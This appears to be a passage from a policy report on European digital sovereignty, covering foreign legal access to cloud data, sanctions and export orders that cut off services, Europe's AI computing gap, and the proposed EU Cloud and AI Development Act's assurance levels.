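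The most useful part would be to rehearse a cut-off. Each operator would disconnect a test copy of its service from foreign updates, license checks and technical support for 90 days, the period the BSI uses in its criteria. Meanwhile, another team would try to move the data and applications to a different supplier. The organisers would record when the ambulance system stopped working, when it missed its first serious security fix, and how long the move took and what it cost.

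They could then compare those results with the scores. If services with one weak dimension coped about as well as balanced ones, that would strongly support allowing compensation. If services with weak enforcement failed regardless of their other scores, enforcement would need a minimum score. A more interesting result would be that weak enforcement did little damage where customers could leave quickly, because the governments could then specify at least one context in which compensation is safe. A rehearsal would not fully reproduce real conditions, because a supplier that has agreed to a test behaves differently from one that faces criminal penalties for continuing the service.

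The trial would also need to collect prices to find out whether minimums leave enough bidders. The Commission could help immediately by publishing how many bidders in its tender reached each level and how their prices compared. Because three winners reached level 3, a stricter minimum would not have left the EU institutions without a supplier. But the result doesn't show what that minimum would have cost, or whether three suppliers would also bid for a contract with a hospital in Bremen, which has far less to spend.

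## Whether a foreign parent company makes a service unreliable

Suppose the Bremen hospital keeps its records with a cloud provider whose parent company is American. The US government could make the parent hand over the records, order it to stop the service, or forbid it to send updates. A defence against one of these dangers can be useless against another, though people in the debate often treat them as one. If the hospital encrypts its records and keeps the key, an American prosecutor can't read them, but the hospital still loses access if the provider switches off the servers.

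Some of the defences involve running software or an AI model on the customer's own machines. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download and run a copy.

| Defence | If a foreign government wants the data | If it orders a stop | If it blocks updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| European data centre with an American owner | No help | No help | No help |
| Encryption key held only by the customer | Protects stored data | No help | No help |
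| European operator running American software | Works if the American supplier has no access | Service continues | Software slowly becomes unsafe |
| Disconnected copy on the customer's machines | Works | Service continues | Software slowly becomes unsafe |
| Open-weight model on the customer's machines | Works | Model continues | Customer keeps the old version |

### When a foreign government wants the data

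The CLOUD Act covers data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", as quoted by the American law firm Cleary Gottlieb. An American parent normally controls what its subsidiaries store, so the law covers the hospital's records even if they are stored in Frankfurt. To get the contents, prosecutors must convince a judge that the data probably contain evidence of a crime. The law is meant for serious crimes such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, according to CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*.

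Intelligence agencies have a broader power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). They can collect foreigners' data from American cloud companies without a warrant, even from servers abroad, as Richard (2025) explained to the French Senate in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*. In an opinion for the German interior ministry, legal scholars at the University of Cologne also concluded that American authorities have far-reaching access to data stored in the EU, according to heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*.

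The testimony Europeans quote most often on this is from Anton Carniaux, then Microsoft France's legal director, who appeared before a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing on 10 June 2025. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never give the US government data it receives through UGAP, the central purchasing body for schools and town halls, without the French authorities' consent. He said he could not guarantee that under oath, but that it had never happened, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. Microsoft can refuse a request that is formally unfounded but must obey a valid one, and it has to ask the American authorities for permission before telling the customer.

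Carniaux described what any company does when a court with power over it gives a valid order. His testimony establishes that American authorities have this legal power, but not that they use it much.

Better evidence on that came eleven months later, when managers from Microsoft, Google and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, testified under oath to the French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Corine de Bilbao, who heads Microsoft France, said the company had never given a foreign authority data from a European public administration, and had one case involving a private company in the past three years. Arnaud David of AWS said it had never given the US government data belonging to a company or government outside the United States in response to a request.

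Those figures suggest that American prosecutors rarely get European organisations' data this way. They are weaker evidence about intelligence agencies. David insisted that his figure included secret requests, but Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud said American rules prevent his company from giving exact numbers of FISA requests. Google can publish only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, could not see how anyone could publish an exact count of requests that the law keeps secret. His doubt is reasonable, and outsiders cannot check the answers. The Microsoft and AWS figures also exclude private individuals' accounts.

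Encryption can make a valid order nearly useless, but only if the provider does not have the key. De Bilbao said that Microsoft cannot supply readable data when the key is in the customer's own safe. But AWS manages its customers' keys by default. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked what share of customers use each kind of encryption. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, didn't know, and AWS had no figure for customers who run their own key hardware. Richard reports that ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, considers encryption an inadequate defence against foreign laws, partly because customers usually keep the keys in the cloud too.

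The Bremen hospital could avoid that mistake by keeping the key on a device in its own building. But it would lose the records if it lost the key, and it would still have to decrypt them for an AI assistant. Using a European operator that gives its American supplier no access avoids many of these problems but costs more. Services with SecNumCloud, the French certificate, are 25% to 40% more expensive than the same provider's uncertified ones, according to figures from the French court of auditors that Richard cites.

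### When a government orders the supplier to stop

The best-known case of an American company apparently cutting off a European customer is disputed. On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to him. In May, citing court staff, Quell (2025) reported in the Associated Press article *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

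Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. He did not deny that Khan had lost his account. According to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*, Microsoft said it had stayed in contact with the court during what it called the "disconnection", but neither side would explain what that involved. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the New York Times that Microsoft said the decision to suspend the account was made in consultation with the court, and that the company had since changed its policy.

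In February 2026 Hugh Milward of Microsoft told the UK House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that responding to the sanction had been the court's decision, not Microsoft's (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy in its account of its dealings with the court and asked the committee to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a digest of reporting by The Register. Microsoft still maintained that it had never suspended services to the court and that the court decided which users had access.

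The versions of events conflict less than they seem to, because the court could keep its Microsoft contract while one of its users lost his account. Nobody has publicly established who closed the account, or what Microsoft would have done if the court had insisted on keeping it open. But even if the court's own staff closed it, they probably did so because of the American sanctions. The case is therefore decent evidence that sanctions can affect an individual through his employer's software, but not that Microsoft would cut off service to a whole institution.

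The case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the same court, is clearer. Washington also sanctioned several of the court's judges, including him. When Latombe asked, Geraud de Lescazes confirmed under oath that Guillou would be unable to open a Gmail account, even for private use. Google tries to let users export their data before it closes an account, if the law allows.

European ownership only partly protects against sanctions like these. Quell reported that Khan's bank accounts in Britain had been blocked too. Banks outside the United States often follow American sanctions because they need to deal in dollars. A European email provider with many American customers could face similar pressure, though Proton did accept Khan as a customer.

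A hospital is much less likely than a war crimes prosecutor to face personal sanctions, so the greater concern is an order that stops a service for everyone. De Bilbao told the inquiry that the probability of this was extremely low or even nonexistent, because it would be suicide for a company that had invested so much in Europe. She added that Microsoft is not the American government. That is true, but the government would be the one giving the order. Four weeks later Anthropic, which also had strong commercial reasons to keep its customers, switched off Fable 5.

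AWS opened a separate European cloud in January 2026, with European staff and a full copy of the source code, and promises customers twelve months' notice before ending a service. David said a study for the Dutch justice ministry found that the events that could interrupt the cloud were improbable. These arrangements would help if the transatlantic cables failed. They would help less if Amazon were ordered to stop the service, because Amazon owns the company that runs it, could replace its managers and could face penalties for disobeying. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with an order in June, so a twelve-month notice period would have meant little. Latombe asked AWS to explain in writing whether its contracts provided for nationalising the European cloud, or at least its buildings and equipment. The staff could keep working against Amazon's wishes only if somebody in Europe had legal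 control of the company.

A disconnected copy of the service is a stronger defence. Microsoft's Azure Local runs on the customer's hardware in the customer's data centre, with no link to Microsoft. Google sells a similar system, and Geraud de Lescazes joked that nobody can disconnect something that isn't connected. However, customers have to run these systems themselves.

Google also promises that, if it has to interrupt its ordinary cloud service, it will give customers access to its code so that those with enough engineers can carry on. But an American order that stopped the service could also forbid sharing the code, because sending source code abroad is much more clearly an export than letting a foreigner use a program. A customer that depends on such a copy should therefore have it before a crisis.

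### When the updates stop

If Washington let existing services run but banned American companies from sending new software to Europe, the hospital could keep using its records system but would no longer receive security updates.

Estimates of how long a customer could manage without updates differ widely. Thales has publicly promised to keep S3NS, its cloud based on Google's technology, running for twelve months if updates fail. Limantour said a system could go without updates for a period counted in half-years before the risk became serious, though he did not know the details of Bleu, the French cloud that uses Microsoft's software. Chatelain mentioned a much shorter period. ANSSI had told the inquiry that attackers take five days on average to find and exploit an unrepaired flaw, and other specialists had said 24 hours.

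These figures measure different things. Attackers can exploit a new flaw within days, but a single flaw is often not enough to get into a well-defended system. Limantour explained that a modern attack may need a chain of ten to twenty small steps, and that defenders can stop it by blocking any one of them. However, Geraud de Lescazes agreed that a *zero-day*, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, can put the service at immediate risk. Twelve months is therefore best understood as how long S3NS expects to keep running, and its service could become dangerous to use well before then.

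Access to the source code lets engineers write their own repairs. S3NS has that access, and AWS says its European teams do too. But reading millions of lines of somebody else's code is slow, and a team that has to repair a flaw in a week will do much better if it has practised.

This danger depends less on the supplier's nationality than on where its software comes from. Google owns 5% of S3NS and has no vote, but S3NS still needs Google's updates. The Bremen hospital's current German supplier likewise needs Microsoft's.

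### What the June order proves

The June order covered two new models from one company and ended in less than three weeks. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days before the order, so few customers had had time to depend on it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) mostly describes interrupted experiments. Security teams had been using Mythos to look for flaws and test their defences.

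It is hard to judge how much those teams lost. If other models could do most of the same work, as Anthropic's own tests suggested, a team could have switched and lost little. If Fable 5 was much better, the loss was serious, but the government also had more reason to worry.

The order proved that customers can lose access within hours to a model running on its developer's servers, regardless of their contracts. It did not show that the US government would cut off an established service, such as email, that millions of Americans also depend on.

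Lawyers disagree about how broadly the same reasoning could apply. Mayer Brown explains that on a broad reading, the Commerce Department can treat remote use of almost any AI-driven cloud product as an export, while on a narrower one, it was only trying to control what these models could produce for attackers. A buyer would have much more to fear from the broad reading.

European buyers can learn more by asking what would have kept them running that weekend.

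A law firm in Hamburg that used Fable 5 through a German-owned reseller would still have lost access to it, because the reseller's software would have sent each question to Anthropic's model, which was no longer available. The order covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as direct exports, so selling access through a German company still required a license. The reseller could have helped only by connecting its customers to a different model, which a good reseller, German or American, might have done by Saturday morning.

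The firm would still have lost access if Anthropic had run the model for it in a data centre in Frankfurt. The order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were and contained no exemption for European servers. Since Anthropic could not tell users' nationalities, even an American lawyer in the Hamburg office would have been cut off. The location of the servers would have mattered only if an independent European operator had held its own copy of the weights, outside Anthropic's control. Developers seldom give others copies of their best models, and once the order was in force, sending the weights to Germany would have required a license.

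An open-weight model on the firm's own computers would have kept working, because no questions would have left the building and the developer could not have taken the model back. If the firm had rented computers from Amazon to run it, an order to Amazon could have stopped the service, but the firm could have moved the same model to a European company's machines. However, running its own model means the firm has to pay for hardware and someone to maintain it, and open-weight models are usually some months behind the best closed ones. An order could also stop an American developer from publishing its next model, so the firm would have to keep using the old one or find a new source.

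For many offices, the cheapest protection is probably to use a closed model every day and keep an open-weight one, already tested on the same documents, in reserve. The firm would still get summaries during the shutdown, though they would be slightly worse.

The European Commission's proposal for CADA addresses this danger more directly than the joint paper does. It would accept foreign-owned clouds at its lowest level, which the Commission expects to cover about 70% of existing public-sector work. According to Mondaq, a provider from outside the EU could qualify at level 3 only if its home country met several conditions, including having no power to force providers to degrade or disrupt their services. It is hard to see how the United States could meet that condition after June. The joint paper has no such test for its trusted partner states, but the two governments could add one without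 excluding anyone by name.

### European owners with American customers and chips

A company with its head office in Europe can still be subject to American law. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Memorandum* (2024), an EU company is outside the CLOUD Act if it has no affiliate in the United States and does too little business there for American courts to claim jurisdiction, which means, among other things, not selling to American customers. If it has an American affiliate, that affiliate must not control the data in Europe. The law firm also advises against giving American citizens access to the data. It sees no way for a company with an American parent to avoid the Act.

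A cloud company in Berlin that opens a sales office in Boston would still meet the joint paper's criterion for the top holding company. But if the Boston staff could log in to the European servers, an American court could demand the Bremen hospital's records through them. Ministers want Europe's technology companies to grow and win customers abroad, which would make them easier for foreign courts to reach. The companies can limit the risk by separating their American business from their European data, and buyers should ask whether they have done so.

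Other countries also make such demands. PUPUWEB reports that a Canadian court ordered the French cloud company OVH to hand over data stored on European servers to Canadian law enforcement. Richard describes Chinese and Indian laws that apply to data stored abroad, and de Bilbao reminded the inquiry that the EU's own rules on electronic evidence let a member state demand data from cloud providers wherever they store it. A supplier may therefore have to obey orders from several governments besides that of the country where it has its head office.

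A supplier's owner can also change. If an American company bought the Bremen hospital's German supplier in the third year of a five-year contract, the hospital would have a supplier with an American parent, even though it had followed the joint paper when it signed. The governments want to protect European companies from harmful takeovers, but a customer can't count on a ministry to block a particular sale. The hospital could ask for a contract that requires advance notice of a change of owner and lets it leave without a penalty. The right to leave would be much more useful if the hospital had already tested how to move its records.

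European clouds depend on the United States most deeply for hardware. They run largely on American chips, and the Commerce Department has much more experience restricting chips than chatbots. Restricting chip sales to Europe, as the department already does for China, would be a drastic step against an ally, and much of the industry would oppose it. AWS alone designs some of its security technology in Germany and assembles the servers for its European data centres in Ireland.

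If it happened, chips already in European data centres would keep working, so the hospital would not lose its records overnight. But its provider would have trouble replacing broken machines and adding new ones, and would eventually have to ration computing power. A provider with spare servers and chips from several makers could maintain its service longer than one without them, even if both were headquartered in Berlin.

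## Whether Europe can build what it wants to stop importing

Europe can already build much of the cloud and office software that its public bodies need. Three of the four groups that won the European Commission's cloud tender in April use technology they develop themselves, and French officials are testing an assistant built on Mistral's models. But Europe depends on others for AI chips, and its best models trail the American and Chinese ones. The investments that governments and companies announced in 2026 would add a lot of computing power, largely with American chips.

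### The size of the gap

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI counts chips by owner, so a chip in an Amazon data centre in Frankfurt adds to the American share.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI computing power in 2031. It projects that China's share will rise from about 11% to 15%, and that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have about twice Europe's share. The forecast belongs to a scenario in which Europe slides into irrelevance, but even that scenario was too optimistic about when the United States would restrict access to frontier models. It had the United States restricting them by country from 2029, according to AI World's *Where is European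 AI compute heading?* (2026), and the June order came three days after the scenario was published.

The gap in models is at least as wide. The writer Dror Poleg calculated from Epoch AI's database of notable models that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. McNeil (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, that Mistral runs one of the largest AI data centres in the EU but has not kept pace with OpenAI or Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek. A weaker model can still summarise a memo or find a document, which is roughly what the German federal government wants its new AI platform to do first.

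The five largest cloud providers in Europe are all American, according to a Commission report that McNeil cites. According to the same report, catching up is expensive partly because electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, so the same data centre can be far cheaper to run in Texas.

Epoch AI found that worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026. The EU's largest AI investment plan, for seven huge computing centres, adds up to about €30 billion over several years if all the money arrives, or about two weeks of worldwide spending at that rate.

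How much this matters depends on whether Europe wants to train AI models or only run them. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) explains that training a large language model takes high-performance computing, but running a finished one takes less, and a small one can run on an ordinary computer. Even if Europe had only 5% of the world's chips, the Bremen hospital could summarise its doctors' letters with an open-weight model on a few of its own machines, provided somebody had trained a good model and published it.

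### What €264 billion a year counts

Using data from six companies, Asterès estimated for CIGREF that Europe spends €264 billion a year on American software and cloud services. It also estimated that this is 83% of the market, which would make the whole market worth about €318 billion and leave about €54 billion for all other suppliers.

If Europe switched suppliers, its customers would still have to pay for the same services, so it would not save €264 billion. Some of that money also stays in Europe, where it pays Microsoft's staff in Munich and the power bills of data centres near Frankfurt. The estimate excludes hardware, such as the Nvidia chips a French company buys for its own data centre, although chips are the dependency Europe would find hardest to end.

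Fermigier wrote in his commentary on the joint paper that the great majority of this money comes from the budgets of CIGREF's members. That can't be right if CIGREF's other figures are correct. Its members spend nearly €100 billion a year on IT worldwide, so even if every euro went to American suppliers, they would account for less than 40% of the total. The rest comes from smaller companies and public bodies, which are harder to persuade because there are so many of them.

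*Impuls zur Stärkung digitaler Souveränität in Deutschland und Europa*, by Bundesbank board member Köhler-Geib, BSI head Plattner and Hesse's digital minister Sinemus, states that Europe imported 80% of its IT infrastructure and technology in 2025. This second widely used figure is close to Asterès' 83% but doesn't confirm it, because the 80% includes infrastructure and suppliers from every country outside Europe.

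### The plans, and who supplies them

On 30 July 2026 the European Commission opened bidding for up to seven *AI gigafactories*, computing centres that would each have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips and be about four times as powerful as the largest data centre now running in the EU. The EU and the member states would pay about €10 billion and private investors about €20 billion, but only about €1 billion had been committed when bidding opened (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*).

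According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the EU and 18 member states will jointly buy computing time from the winners rather than fund construction directly, so that private investors know there will be at least one large customer. The tender's first deadline was 12 November, but on 5 November the organisers announced an extension. The latest date now listed in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) is 4 February 2027.

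Germany aims to quadruple its AI computing capacity by 2030. This target and the EU's gigafactory plan are less impressive beside worldwide growth. The computing power behind AI models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, the world total doubles in seven months and quadruples in fourteen. Growth will probably slow, but it would have to fall to about 41% a year for Germany to keep its present share by quadrupling its capacity between 2026 and 2030. The gigafactories would more than double the capacity of the EU's network of 19 AI data centres, but Europe's share would still shrink unless growth elsewhere slowed a great deal.

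The bidders include AION, a French group led by Scaleway with Inria among its members, according to Glenn Lockwood, who follows supercomputing projects. AION eventually aims for computing power equivalent to 288,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Germany has several competing bids, and Deutsche Telekom has discussed a partnership with the Canadian investment company Brookfield. If AION wins, Inria's researchers might get easier access to computing time, and the Center could benefit.

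France is also attracting foreign investors. On the day DFKI and Inria signed their agreement at VivaTech, Euronews' *Von Foxconn bis Nvidia* (2026) described large AI infrastructure contracts that Nvidia, Mistral and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn had concluded at the fair. Cheap nuclear power and local talent were the main attractions. These projects put computing power in France, but the chips would still come from an American supplier, which would matter in an export dispute.

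The newest plans come from a summit in Paris on 2 December, where Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens promised to work together on AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Mistral and ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, want to build computing capacity in Europe. Airbus, ASML, BMW and Siemens want to set up large design centres for chips used in cars, aircraft and robots. BMW, Mistral and Siemens plan AI models for designing vehicles and simulating crashes. The French presidency estimated that the companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035. That estimate comes from a government promoting its own initiative, so it shouldn't be relied on unless the method behind it is published. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than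 €3 billion, a small sum compared with the estimate.

At the same summit, seven countries including France and Germany launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. It seems to be a renamed version of the European Frontier AI initiative that the two governments had promised in July. The laboratory is supposed to look beyond large language models, at research too slow for venture capital and too expensive for universities. Its private partners, among them the American chipmaker AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, have promised €800 million over five years, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). The participating countries plan to add 100 million chip-hours a year on public computers, which equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, or roughly a ninth of one gigafactory.

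| Plan | Money | What comes from outside Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Seven AI gigafactories | About €30 billion, mostly uncommitted in July | American chips, possibly Canadian capital |
| Projects announced at VivaTech | Large contracts, total unclear | Foxconn (Taiwan) and Nvidia (United States) as partners |
| EFAI | More than €1 billion, of which €800 million private | AMD (United States) as a founding partner |
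| Alliance of eight companies | No total for their joint projects | The companies are European, but new computing centres will probably need American chips |

Only the chip design centres aim directly at the hardware problem, and they design chips rather than manufacture them. Almost all of the world's AI computing power comes from a single chip manufacturer in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that the Commission hopes the gigafactories will eventually lead to European-designed AI processors made in the EU, but the tender does not require this.

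Köhler-Geib and colleagues more realistically expect that no state will build a fully independent chip supply chain, even in the long term. They would instead map where the rest of the world depends on Europe, and use that dependence in trade talks to get guarantees of supply. ASML's machines are the obvious example. Europe would still rely on imported chips, but the US government would have a reason to hesitate before cutting them off, which is probably as much protection as Europe can get this decade.

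### What French and German industry asked for

In January 2025, the French embassy in Berlin started a dialogue in which French and German companies described what they need from AI. More than 100 industry representatives took part in its workshops. *French-German Executive’s Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence for Industry*, by Fraunhofer, Inria and Institut Mines-Télécom, presented the results on 17 April 2026, two months before VivaTech. Two of its seven chapters cover computing infrastructure and the rules for it, and the others cover healthcare, manufacturing, media, energy and food.

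On infrastructure, the companies wanted a definition of sovereignty for each layer of technology (hardware, software, data and services) and an independent EU authority to give a "stamp of approval" to products that meet it. They also warned that overly strict requirements could slow European suppliers down just as they are starting. The joint paper in June defined sovereignty by six dimensions instead of by layer, and did not provide for an authority.

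The healthcare chapter has the clearest explanation of why good research so often goes unused. Many promising algorithms never reach patients because testing and approval are slow. Hospitals can also lose income if an AI program keeps people out of hospital, because France and Germany largely pay them for the treatments they carry out. The three institutes recommend that researchers and hospital staff form teams to build, test and introduce tools in months instead of years. They also want trials in which part of the payment depends on whether patients get better.

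Some manufacturers still run on spreadsheets and have no orderly data for an AI system to use. Small companies find existing products expensive to adapt. The institutes recommend joint pilot projects, AI components that a factory can combine as it needs, and help with the cost of installing them. They think general-purpose language models are of limited use on a production line because they lack information about a company's own machines.

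The other recommendations are more specialised. Publishers want to be paid when developers train models on their articles. Energy companies want models whose outputs are consistent with the physics of a power grid, since a plausible but wrong answer from a chatbot could cause a blackout. Farmers' data is stored in incompatible systems, so the institutes want a common European data space for agriculture.

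These proposals are sensible and more concrete than most of the joint paper, but they lack budgets and deadlines. According to Institut Mines-Télécom's *Franco-German dialogue between AI industry leaders*, they are supposed to feed into a joint European industrial project on AI, which could bring money later. Inria's German partner in this work was Fraunhofer, a large network of applied research institutes, rather than DFKI, so the Center will need to show what it can do for industry that Inria and Fraunhofer aren't already planning.

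### Gaia-X and Airbus

Germany and France tried something similar in 2020, when they launched Gaia-X with 22 founding companies and organisations, half from each country. The founders wanted common rules that would let different suppliers' services work together and companies share data without losing control of it, though many people expected a European rival to Amazon's cloud. Gaia-X produced such rules, along with labels and software for checking whether a service follows them. American cloud companies joined as members, and Scaleway left in 2021, partly because of their influence.

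Gaia-X has had little effect on what customers buy. Fraunhofer, Inria and Institut Mines-Télécom list it among several European standards initiatives that so far have "a limited operational and business impact". This judgment carries some weight because the institutes are sympathetic to the idea and, a few paragraphs later, recommend promoting Gaia-X's standards further.

Their description of the market suggests some reasons. Companies keep data to themselves because it gives them an advantage, and sharing it safely takes a lot of work without automated tools, which are not yet available everywhere. The organization that prepares the data often doesn't profit from it. For example, a hospital pays to put its records into a common format, and a drug company benefits. The two countries' markets also differ. Telecoms companies compete with IT suppliers in Germany but are more separate from cloud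 companies in France. A simpler reason is that a town hall needs a working service rather than a set of rules, and Amazon had a service to rent.

Supporters of joint projects prefer to cite Airbus. Köhler-Geib and colleagues want an "AI Airbus", in which two to four countries would each contribute an experienced company and some capital, and the EU would pay the new company to develop a second European frontier model (presumably after Mistral's). Airbus shows that a Franco-German company can catch up with American competitors when governments stay committed. But it started in 1970, and the three officials describe it as firmly established only by the 1990s. Airlines also keep an aircraft for decades, while users can replace a language model within months, so if an AI company took twenty years to catch up, the models it set out to match would no longer be in use.

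Airbus shows the importance of having a product and customers. The Center would at least build prototypes, which puts it ahead of Gaia-X at the same stage, but it has no guaranteed buyers.

### What a research center can add

The best argument for the Center is that it would work on the step where European research tends to stall. The industry dialogue recommends mixed hospital teams, which are close to what DFKI and Inria want from their Project Factory. Small specialised models also need far less computing power than frontier models, and they depend on industrial data that European companies have and American ones mostly don't. Köhler-Geib and colleagues give specialised industrial models 4 points out of 5 for their effect on digital sovereignty and think they could come soon. They give a second frontier model 5 points, but it would take longer.

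The Center could also help keep good researchers in Europe. A doctoral student in Nancy would have one more reason not to leave for California if she could work with a team in Saarbrücken, test her method in a factory and then take a permanent job across the border. But the Center may not have enough money to keep her, and it has not published a budget. EFAI now has the same aim and far more to spend. Its private partners alone have promised an average of €160 million a year, more than twice the public grants that DFKI listed for 2025 across all its work.

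Part of the case against is that the Center is small. It has announced no plan to train a frontier model and would not have replaced Fable 5 in June. Even a much richer Center would do little to reduce the €264 billion, because its kind of project seldom replaces anything Europe imports. A brain-controlled robot arm or a sign language translator would be a new product, and the hospital in Bremen would still need Microsoft's updates if it bought both. To reduce imports, the institutes would have to choose different projects, such as tools for moving an office's files and forms out of Microsoft 365. These would be valuable but not very attractive to AI researchers.

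Many of the obstacles in the dialogue's report are also outside a laboratory's control. A laboratory can't change how France pays its hospitals by building a prototype, and a factory that runs on spreadsheets needs to organise its data before it needs a better model. The Center's think tank could press governments to change the payment rules, which might help medical AI more than another algorithm would.

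The Center will probably have a useful but small effect, mainly on specialised products and people's careers, and almost none on Europe's dependence on American chips, cloud services and frontier models. A large budget or a first round of projects aimed at replacing imported software would be good reasons to expect more.

### How to judge the Center in 2028

By the end of 2028 the Center's first programs should be about two years old. Partnerships, events and funded projects will be the easiest things to count, but they would show only how active the Center is.

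A better measure is how many prototypes a customer has paid for and still uses a year after the project ends. For a small center, three or four would be a good result after two years, especially in medicine, where approval is slow. DFKI and Inria could provide a baseline by publishing the same figure for the nine joint projects they ran before the Center existed. If two of those nine led to a product and the Center's projects do no better, the Project Factory has added little.

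Each prototype should also pass a test, based on the June order, of whether it would keep working if its American suppliers had to stop serving Europeans immediately. A factory assistant would pass if it ran an open-weight model on site and fail if it depended on a model hosted in California. The institutes could publish the share of prototypes that pass, which would cost almost nothing.

Where doctoral students and engineers work two years after leaving, and how many took a job across the border, matter more than how many people attended a summer school. For start-ups, a useful figure is how many still have their head office in Europe after their first large investment round, since an American buyer could otherwise end up with the results.

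The institutes should publish what the Center costs and how much of its funding is permanent. Five products in use would be an excellent result for €5 million a year but a disappointing one for €100 million.

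## Whether the paper will shape law and public purchasing

The joint paper can change what public bodies buy only if buyers adopt its criteria voluntarily or lawmakers put them into binding rules. The two governments mainly hope to influence the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which would bind every EU country directly. The European Commission's proposal for the act already covers much of what they want, often in stricter terms.

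The Commission states in its proposal for CADA that three non-EU hyperscalers control over 70% of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. CADA would speed up permits for data centres to help triple the EU's capacity in five to seven years, the Commission's aim. It would also grade the cloud services that public bodies use, which is the part that matters most for the joint paper.

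### The four assurance levels

A *Union assurance level* is one of four grades of sovereignty, from 1 (lowest) to 4. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria. At every level, the provider must have a legal base in the EU and keep customers' data there unless the customer asks otherwise. At level 4, sensitive data may not leave the EU at all.

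| Level | Foreign parent company | Staff and support | Software from outside the EU | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Support may come from outside the EU, with safeguards | Few limits | The provider itself |
| 2 | Allowed, if safeguards prevent foreign interference | In the EU | Source code audits of security-relevant parts, a plan for replacing the software | Independent auditor |
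| 3 | Only from countries that the Commission has approved | EU citizens, in the EU | As at level 2 | Independent auditor |
| 4 | Not allowed | EU citizens, in the EU | No foreign control over how the software develops | Independent auditor |

The paper's level numbers look like those in the Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework, but the requirements differ, so a service's level in the April tender would not apply under the paper.

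An American company could reach level 1 through a subsidiary in Dublin or Frankfurt. Whether it could reach level 2 is harder to judge. A provider with a foreign owner would have to show that neither the owner nor its government can read customers' data, interrupt the service or make the provider enforce foreign sanctions. Taken literally, this requirement would exclude every wholly American-owned cloud, because the parent company has to obey orders like the one Anthropic received in June. But the criterion requires the "necessary legal, technical and organisational measures", and a lenient auditor might accept a separate board and encryption keys held by the customer. The provider would choose and pay the auditor, though the fee could not depend on the result.

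The Commission writes in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, that the "sovereign" versions of their services that cloud companies now sell do not solve the core problem. The criteria could still allow those versions to pass at level 2, which would be odd given that statement.

Level 3 includes something close to the joint paper's trusted partner states, but with conditions that the two governments left out. The Commission could approve a country only if it met six conditions. For example, the country must have no power to make providers disrupt a service, must have adequate data protection, and must open its cloud market and public contracts to European companies. It must also have no measures that stop providers from supplying state-of-the-art technology, as the June order did. The Commission would publish the list of approved countries and remove any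 that stopped qualifying.

S3NS, the French-controlled cloud that uses Google's software, could plausibly reach level 3, since its staff already check Google's updates and have access to the source code. It would fail level 4 because Google decides how the software develops. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* explains that level 4 would close this gap in France's SecNumCloud certificate. The firm also notes that CADA would restore, in binding law, the protection from foreign legislation that France failed to keep in EUCS, so France has good reason to support it.

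### Who would have to use which level

Within a year of CADA's entry into force, each member state would have to identify the public activities that help preserve "public order" and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each. It would repeat this every two years. The activities could be in fields such as health, energy, transport, policing, justice and defence. Officials would consider how sensitive the data is, and what would happen if a foreign government obtained it or the service stopped. All other public activities would need only level 1.

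Countries would remain responsible for the assessment, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. However, the Commission would write the methodology and could impose a different level if it considered a country's choice inappropriate. On its blog Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington still expects large differences between countries and warns that public bodies may put off moving to the cloud until they know which level they need.

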